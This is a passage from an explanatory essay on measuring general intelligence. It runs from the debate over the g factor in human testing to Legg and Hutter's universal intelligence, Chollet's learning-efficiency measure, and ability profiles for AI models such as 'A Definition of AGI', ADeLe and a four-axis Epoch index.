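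The biological evidence is harder to interpret. Tredoux cites a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence in adults, and Kovacs and Conway cite research in which the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, explained 10% of the variance in *g*. Intelligence scores are also partly heritable. But Shalizi notes that a sum of heritable traits is itself heritable, even if it combines traits as different as height and blood fat. Similarly, if the size of each brain region affected only the processes in that region, total brain size would still correlate with the total score.

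A trait that improved every process, such as faster nerve signals, would be a real common cause. Neither of the newer theories rules this out. Mutualism allows the limits of different abilities to correlate, and Kovacs and Conway accept that *g* may have sources besides executive processes, but they argue that speed and efficiency explain only part of *g*. They also point out that general factors from different sets of tests can have different brain correlates despite being almost identical statistically, which is hard to explain if *g* is one feature of the brain.

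Tredoux's more basic objection to Thomson is that the bonds are just general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces", since any bond can contribute to any test. This is largely right for predicting scores, because a person's average across all the bonds can be used in place of *g*. But improving a single general ability should raise every score, whereas improving one bond should raise only the scores on tests that use it.

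### Evidence that could decide

More factor analysis of test scores won't show whether the general factor is an ability or a summary. Van der Maas and colleagues note that their simplest model and a one-factor model imply the same correlations, so no sample of scores, however large, could tell them apart. Scores can still rule out particular versions of a theory, as they did with Spearman's original claim that one factor explained all the correlations. In *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (2014), the philosopher Kent Johnson treats factor analysis as an example of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits more than one theory.

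Training experiments are more promising because the theories predict different results. Suppose training strengthens all the processes one test uses. If each test uses half the pool in Thomson's model, every other test should improve immediately by about half as much. In the mutualism simulation, raising the limit of one ability should raise each of the others by a sixth as much, but only after those abilities have had time to grow. Process overlap theory predicts that vocabulary training will help mainly on verbal tests, while better executive processes will help on many kinds of test, especially for people whose executive processes were holding them back. If *g* is a separate cause, people can improve at one skill without changing *g* or their other abilities.

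Finding no wide benefits would therefore count against mutualism more than against *g*. Kovacs and Conway already doubt that learning in one area helps much in distant ones, and they think mutualism explains clusters of similar abilities better than it explains *g*. Wide benefits would be harder to interpret, since the training might have improved executive processes, general ability or just motivation. Researchers would need to check whether gains in one ability regularly come before gains in another, which they could do by repeating tests over several years.

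Brain imaging could help distinguish between the two overlap theories. If Thomson was right, the tests that correlate most strongly with *g* should activate the most brain areas, wherever those areas are. Kovacs and Conway predict instead that how strongly a test correlates with *g* will depend on how heavily it uses particular areas, mainly in the prefrontal cortex.

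## Two theoretical definitions of general intelligence

Supporters and critics of *g* both start from test scores and argue about what lies behind them. Some AI researchers have instead defined intelligence first and then derived a way to measure it. With a good enough definition, analysts would not have to decide for themselves which tasks belong in a test or how much each should count. The two best-known attempts, from 2007 and 2019, differ on whether a system's initial knowledge should raise or lower its score.

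### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To formalize this, they describe every task as an exchange of signals. The agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. A good player who keeps seeing two heads will suspect that the coins are biased and change strategy.

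An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

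Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about a millionth. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, and then gives 58. Many explanations likewise fit what an agent has seen so far in an unfamiliar environment, and the weights favour agents that assume the simplest one is right.

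A specialist scores badly on this definition. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a very high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that people may not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

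Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find $K$, a programmer would have to check that no shorter program describes the same environment, but some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Someone who finds a 50-bit description knows that $K$ is at most 50, but may never rule out a 49-bit description. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a definition rather than a test, though they suggest approximating it by testing agents in a large sample of randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls building a practical test "not straightforward".

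### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments there is. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Two agents and two environments are enough to show why the choice matters:

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if $K$ is 2 for A and 4 for B | Score if $K$ is 4 for A and 2 for B |
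|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.213 |

On the first machine, A has a weight of $2^{-2}$, or 0.25, and B has a weight of $2^{-4}$, or 0.0625. Agent 1 scores $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.0625 \times 0.1 = 0.231$, more than twice as much as agent 2. On the second machine, B is the simpler environment, and agent 2 scores more than twice as much as agent 1, even though neither agent has changed.

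Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translator program, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator to $K$. This makes little difference when $K$ measures the complexity of a very long text. But in Legg and Hutter's formula $K$ is an exponent, so a translator of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

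Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent could. One of their constructions uses an environment in which the right first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the wrong one leads to no reward. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. Leike and Hutter put AIXI near the bottom of the scale by making its first action the wrong one. On another reference machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

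A bad choice of machine can also make AIXI act badly, because AIXI uses the machine to judge which environments are likely. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that expects to lose all future reward if it departs from a fixed routine. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, this agent never tries anything else, so it never learns that its expectation was wrong.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, and their proofs don't show that switching between ordinary programming languages would much change which agents count as intelligent. But to exclude the contrived machines, we need a rule for what counts as a natural one, and nobody has found a satisfactory rule. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't help, because someone must then choose the standard machine. The weights were supposed to replace human judgement about which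 tasks matter, but they still depend on it through the choice of machine. Some critics also reject the principle behind the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on decisions with missing data, supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### What "no free lunch" implies

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. This may seem to rule out general intelligence.

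Prediction gives the simplest illustration. There are eight possible sequences of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. Suppose one program predicts the third digit by repeating the second, and another by reversing it. Each is right for four of the eight sequences. No program can do better, because each possible pair of first two digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. However, if 000 and 111 occur more often than the other six, the program that repeats the second digit is right more often.

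So no system is best at every conceivable problem, and any ranking of systems depends on an assumption about which problems matter. Systems can still differ in how good they are at the problems in our world, which have a lot of structure that a system can learn. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't weight environments equally. They are right, but then one agent can rank above another only because the weights are unequal, which makes the weights' dependence on the reference machine a more serious problem.

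In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) accepts that real problems are not a random sample of conceivable ones, but he still rejects the idea of universal intelligence. He considers human intelligence broad but specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through all of a small number of points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to state which tasks it covers, and that for now these should be tasks that matter to people.

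### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet's main complaint is that a benchmark score on a known task measures skill, which developers can raise without making a system any more adaptable, either by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. A table that stores a good action for every kind of situation could play any video game well if its makers could generate unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When the public got access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

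It's more reasonable to treat skill as a sign of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably learn many other things in the same way. Intelligence tests for people rely on a similar inference, and on the assumption that nobody has practised for them. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill differently.

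Legg and Hutter, by contrast, "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an enormous table of precomputed answers. An agent that learns faster does better on their measure because it collects more reward, but knowledge it had at the start helps just as much. Their approach is reasonable if we want to know what a system can do, but Chollet wants to know how well it would cope with a task that neither the system nor its developers had prepared for.

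Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what the system knew beforehand, how much training it received, and how far the test goes beyond that training. Like Legg and Hutter, he measures information by program length.

**Priors** are the share of this solution that the system contains before training. If a programmer with access to the system could write the solution by adding only 800 bits, the system's priors are 0.2.

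**Experience** is the share that the training supplies, counting only information relevant and new to the system. A repeated lesson counts again only if the system didn't learn it the first time, so a slow learner can have more than 1 unit of experience.

**Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing when a programmer has both the untrained system and the simplest program that gets everything in the training right. It is zero if that program also passes the test. In Chollet's example, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is to label only positive numbers "true", but this fails on a new point at −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Legg and Hutter reward agents for betting on the simplest explanation,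 but Chollet thinks the simplest rule for past data often leaves out what a system will need later.

**Scope** is the set of tasks that count, which are those that the evaluator values and the system can learn well enough.

In outline, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the required skill and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. $GD$ is the generalization difficulty, $P$ the priors and $E$ the experience. The sum runs over the courses of training, $C$, that bring the system up to the required skill, and each term is multiplied by the probability of its course, $p_C$. If half of the courses work, the system gets about half the credit.

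Now suppose that three systems always reach the same skill on the 1,000-bit task, and set $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$ to 1:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| System with built-in knowledge | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The fast and slow learners start with the same 200 bits and take the same course, which presents another 200 relevant bits five times. The fast learner absorbs them the first time, and the slow learner only the fifth time. Both have to work out the remaining 600 bits for themselves. A benchmark of skill would rate them equally, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner is three times as intelligent, rather than five, because the priors count too. The third system's developers built in 700 bits, which lowers its result because its priors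 are higher and it has less left to work out.

### Problems with Chollet's measure

Chollet's measure is also a single number, so, like any average, it can hide differences between systems. It can even favour narrow systems, because the scope includes only tasks that a system is able to learn. For example, a system that can learn only one task, with a result of 1.5, has an average of 1.5. A system that matches it on that task and can also learn nine others, with a result of 0.5 on each, averages 0.6 and so ranks lower. Chollet avoids this by comparing systems only over a scope they share and at a fixed level of skill, but the evaluator has to choose both the scope and the skill level.

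*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) praises definitions of this kind for shifting attention from the results of training to its efficiency. But results and efficiency are hard to separate, because the required level of skill can determine which system looks more efficient. Legg and Hutter describe two agents that learn at very different rates. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while the other explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. The first agent is the more efficient learner if the required skill is 0.9, but only the second reaches a required skill of 1.0.

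Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's. It uses the same kind of program length, which depends on the reference machine and can't be computed in general, and it requires the shortest solution to every task. He admits that it would be "generally impractical" to quantify everything a system knows beforehand, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. For comparisons with people, he proposes tests that require only what humans seem to know from birth about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles on this principle. By design, such tests measure how efficiently a system learns the kinds of things people find easy to learn.

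Language models make the problem of priors much worse, because developers train them on a large part of all public text. The text is experience if we treat the training procedure as the system, but if we treat the finished model as the system, what it learned from the text is part of its priors. Either way, the text belongs in the formula's denominator, and nobody knows how much of it to count. Only relevant information matters, so knowing French history wouldn't lower a model's result on a logic puzzle. But an evaluator would have to work out how much of the puzzle's solution was already in the text, which is hard because a puzzle that looks new may closely resemble thousands of published ones.

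A more practical approach is to measure only what a model learns during an experiment. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) did this with current AI agents in chess, Go and Hex, comparing their performance with the money spent on their learning. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level, but the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a higher level doesn't always mean more efficient learning. In the adventure game NetHack, only one of six models improved reliably. These results support Chollet's distinction between skill and learning, but they don't measure intelligence as he defines it. The efficiency figures depend on what companies charge for their models, and the experiment can't rule out the influence of what the models had already read about chess and Go. *Agent Plasticity* describes the measure as "protocol-dependent" and warns against using it as a universal ranking.

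Intelligence is also probably more than efficient learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday concept reduces to it. An experienced doctor who has stopped learning quickly can still reason well about a difficult case. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that tests based on Chollet's definition may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle. It also points out the definition's main advantage, which is that developers can't easily satisfy it by accumulating training data.

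### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. By generality they mean how well and how reliably a system performs across many tasks. They reject the common assumptions that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence and that intelligence is a real property that explains good performance. Like the critics of *g*, they argue that scores on different tasks could correlate because the tasks make overlapping demands. They also show that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is fairly weak evidence against intelligence tests, because people may prefer an answer for its style.

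Dhar and colleagues' first definition of generality is average performance on tasks drawn at random from some distribution. Legg and Hutter's score has nearly the same form, with $2^{-K}$ as the weights. However, Dhar and colleagues require the evaluator to choose the distribution, and do not claim to have found the one correct distribution themselves. Others can see and criticize the evaluator's choice.

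Estimating this average requires many different tasks. Dhar and colleagues claim that the error shrinks with the square root of the total number of questions, but an earlier step in their proof doesn't support this. That step adds two error terms, one from using a limited number of questions per task and one from using a limited number of tasks. With 25 tasks of 10,000 questions each, and leaving out constants, the terms are $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$ and $1/\sqrt{25}$, which add up to 0.21. The proof's final formula gives $1/\sqrt{250{,}000}$, or 0.002. Adding more questions to the same 25 tasks could not bring the sum of the two terms below 0.2.

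Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough, because a system that fails only on hard tasks is more predictable than one that fails on easy ones. They therefore define a second measure, which is higher when a system's successes are close together on a scale of difficulty. Suppose there are four levels of difficulty, and replace the integral in their formula with a sum over the levels:

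| System | Levels solved | Average | Generality (second measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 2 | 50% | 1.41 |
| Y | 1 and 4 | 50% | 0.47 |
| Z | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 100% | 0.45 |

The generality measure separates X from Y, which have the same average. But Z, which solves everything, gets the lowest result because its successes are spread over the whole scale. A system that solved only the easiest level would have no spread, so its generality would be infinite. Generality can be interpreted only alongside the average, so even this replacement for intelligence needs at least two numbers.

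## The case for a profile of abilities instead of one number

Dhar and colleagues needed a second number because an average can hide where a system fails. Other researchers prefer an ability profile, with a separate score for each kind of ability. They argue that two systems with the same total can fail at different things, and that many tasks need several abilities at once, so excellence in one can't make up for the lack of another.

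Suppose system A scores 60 on each of ten abilities, while system B scores 100 on six and 0 on the other four. Both average 60, but B fails every task that needs any of the four. Suppose also that a score of 60 means a 60% chance of meeting a task's demands on that ability, independently of the others. A then has a 36% chance of completing a task that needs two abilities. B can complete tasks for 15 of the 45 possible pairs, or 33%, so the two systems do about equally well on a random selection of such tasks. But someone who knows B's profile can give it only tasks that need one of those 15 pairs, and B will complete them all. Nobody can tell from A's profile which tasks A will complete.

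### When strengths can offset weaknesses

An average is a compensatory score, because a high result on one ability can offset a low result on another. A non-compensatory score limits or rules out such offsetting. The strictest kind is simply the lowest of the separate scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places these options on one scale with the generalized mean of $n$ scores $s_i$:

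$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. Very negative values of $p$ give the lowest score. The table applies all four to A, B and a third system, C, which scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on one.

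| System | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |

C beats A on the first two measures and loses on the other two. To choose between them, we have to decide how much one serious weakness matters. Anyone who publishes an average has already made that decision for their readers.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and "A Definition of AGI"

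Psychologists widely use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, to profile human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes its three levels: the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. The model comes from a century of factor analyses of people's test scores, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. Under this model, the broad and narrow abilities are worth measuring as well as *g*.

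In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted this model to machines. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". They left out six of the 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination. They also split long-term memory into storing and retrieving, and put reaction time under speed. Each of the resulting ten abilities contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100.

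| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
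| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The profile is much more informative than the total. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics but none for memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling an address a user mentioned earlier in the day. Both models score four points for retrieval, all for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the four available for avoiding invented facts.

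The project's page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so this profile doesn't cover the models of 2026. In principle anyone can extend it, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let graders judge the results by hand, though different graders may reach different totals.

### A profile that ends in a total

The score in *A Definition of AGI* has ten parts, but the paper became known for its two totals. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total "could be misleading". They give the example of a system that scores 90% but has no memory storage, which would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile as well. A system needs full marks on every part to reach 100%, but at any lower total, high scores on some parts can offset low scores on others.

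The weights are also debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues count all ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Within those abilities, planning is worth one point and the quality of the system's synthesised voice is worth three. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological model but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability, so a system with perfect reasoning but no sensory or motor ability would score only 50%.

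Fourati rescored the two models by averaging the generalized mean over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%. These lower figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to improvement in the weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary total would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%.

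Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that GPT-5's scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, 10% to 18% depending on the model version, are much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on any benchmark depends on how hard its makers chose to make it.

It is also not obvious that a score should let strengths make up for so little of a model's weakness elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how users make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to work from, and for unreliable recall by giving it a search tool. They think these workarounds hide real weaknesses, and note that long texts are expensive to process and don't work for tasks that build up weeks of context. But a long text may be good enough for a task that takes an hour.

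### Human categories applied to machines

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that an existing theory fixed the ten abilities in advance, so developers can't redefine general intelligence around whatever their system does well. But the theory doesn't determine how to adapt the tests, how to weight the results, or whether a machine has an ability if it needs careful prompting to show it.

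A deeper problem is that categories psychologists derived from differences between people may not describe machines well. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) propose a different profile in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and argue in an earlier version that "working memory" and "processing speed" reveal little about machines. Results from Hendrycks and colleagues give this some support. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory of text, which was tested with tasks such as repeating and reordering short lists. GPT-5 is much better at handling long documents, but that improvement is counted under reading. Speed is also hard to interpret as an ability, because the same model answers faster on better hardware and slower when it reasons at length.

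The categories also overlap, so one missing function can look like several separate weaknesses. A model that couldn't process images would lose all ten points for visual processing, another four for visual working memory, and more on the speed tests that use images.

Researchers could instead use factor analysis to find the categories in the AI results themselves. But the ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' paper, points out that this method detects only abilities on which the models in a sample differ, so it misses any that all of them have or all of them lack. Memory storage is an example, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The team also notes that different analyses have found one, two or three factors in language models, and attributes this to changes in the models and narrow choices of benchmark.

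### ADeLe: matching abilities to demands

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe ("AI Evaluation with Demand Levels"), first rates how much of each ability a question demands. It then uses a model's answers to work out the level of demand the model can handle in each.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A further rating records how hard it is to guess the answer. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

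The ratings showed that some benchmarks test more than their names suggest. For example, one set of civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning but also requires most of the other abilities to a considerable degree.

To derive a model's profile, Zhou and colleagues take one scale at a time and keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. As in item response theory, the model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the nearly 3,800 questions used to estimate that ability. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions to the benchmark would have lowered this percentage to below 40% but left the ability at 4.3.

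A model's profile also depends only on its own answers, while its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change with other models' results. However, at the top of the scale, where there are few questions, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model fails completely at an imaginary level 20, and they give this point half of the total weight when they fit the curve.

A profile of abilities can explain why a model fails a question. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. Comparing totals would wrongly suggest success, because the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5.

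### How well ADeLe predicts success

Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe on 15 models. For each model, they trained a program to estimate the probability of a correct answer from a question's 19 ratings. They judged the estimates by AUROC, which is easiest to understand with two questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the program rated the first as more likely to succeed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are averages over the models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

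| Information about each question | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of ratings predicts success better than a single difficulty rating every time, but its lead in AUROC shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks, the case that matters most to someone with a new use for a model. Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. It matched ADeLe on familiar tasks (0.84), but reached only 0.79 on new tasks and did far worse on new benchmarks. Average accuracy alone has an AUROC of 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance of success.

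Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. The figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

These programs learn directly from the question ratings and don't use the ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that does. It subtracts each demand from the matching ability, converts each difference into a chance of success, and combines the chances with a generalized mean. The best version reached 0.76, only a little better than a trained program given a single difficulty rating. So the profile is useful for explaining failures, but most of ADeLe's predictive advantage comes from the detailed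 description of the questions.

The formula can also be used to test whether strengths offset weaknesses. A plain average of the chances gave an AUROC of 0.741, the geometric mean gave 0.738, and setting $p$ to 0.25, which lies between the two, gave 0.757. Strengths therefore seem to partly offset weaknesses, though the differences are small.

ADeLe's published results cover only text, and the newest OpenAI model among the 15 tested was o1. The best of those models already answered a good share of the level 5 questions correctly, so testing current models would require harder questions.

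### Four axes for people and models

A September 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index uses far fewer abilities than ADeLe, but places people and models on the same scales. It adds nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, using their published benchmark results.

A single axis can't accommodate both people and AI models, because they find different benchmarks hard. Science and engineering graduates scored 98% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI. On a single axis, GPQA would have to be harder than ARC-AGI to fit the human results and easier to fit the models' results. An earlier stage of the work avoided this contradiction by dropping eight benchmarks that people find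 easy.

The extended index instead gives every test-taker four abilities and every benchmark a weight for each of them. It adds up the weighted abilities, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty, and converts the result into an expected score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate. The names of the four axes come from the benchmarks that depend most heavily on each:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, in most runs |
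|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | No recent models tested |

Models lead in science partly because the benchmarks reward recall across a whole field. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43%, compared with 81% for the best model.

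Four axes fit the data far better than one. Each version of the statistical model predicted one hidden score at a time from the others, and its total was the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the true scores. The four-axis version's total was about 1,000 points higher, with a standard error of 33. Since the data mix people and machines, much of this gain may come from the differences between them, so the result doesn't show that four axes are needed to describe machines alone.

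Where people and models fall on these axes is much less certain. Scores fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. To get one set, the analysts required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and weighted the calculation toward results in which each new release in a model family improves on the last.

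Even then, four of the ten runs fit the scores equally well but placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence and close to overtaking every human group on agentic capabilities. The available scores are therefore not enough to determine whether the best models have passed the average person on fluid intelligence.

Even in the four-axis index, strength on one axis can offset weakness on another, because the index adds them together. The analysts also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation never converged. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and predicted less well.

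### The costs of giving up the total

Profiles need much more data than a single score. ADeLe needs a model's answers to thousands of individual questions, so outsiders who have only the published percentages can't produce a profile. The test can be shortened, since Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from 6,179 questions as from the full set. More calculation can't replace the scores missing from the four-axis index, so someone has to run the older benchmarks on current models and test more people on the newer ones.

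The choice of abilities also depends on the analyst. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten, ADeLe uses 18 and the extended index finds four. Long-term memory storage, the lowest score in GPT-5's profile, has no scale of its own in the other two. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check how well the abilities predict results and keep those that help. But the choice mattered in Zhou and colleagues' own comparison, where Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use, had an AUROC of only 0.66 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for ADeLe. Researchers also can't use prediction to judge the value of an ability that the benchmarks hardly test. Only about 300 of the questions behind the ADeLe profiles are much use for measuring the understanding of other minds.

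Finally, a profile's users may still need to weigh its parts, though not always. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so any sensible weights put it ahead. Systems A and B each score higher on some abilities, so their ranking depends on the weights. An employer can choose between them by what a job demands, but a government that wants to know how fast AI is improving overall has no particular job in mind. It must either follow several trends at once or choose weights and return to a single number.

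## What lies behind the general factor in AI benchmark scores

How much a government would lose by relying on a single score depends on why AI benchmark scores rise together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do completely unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers do the work to improve them all.

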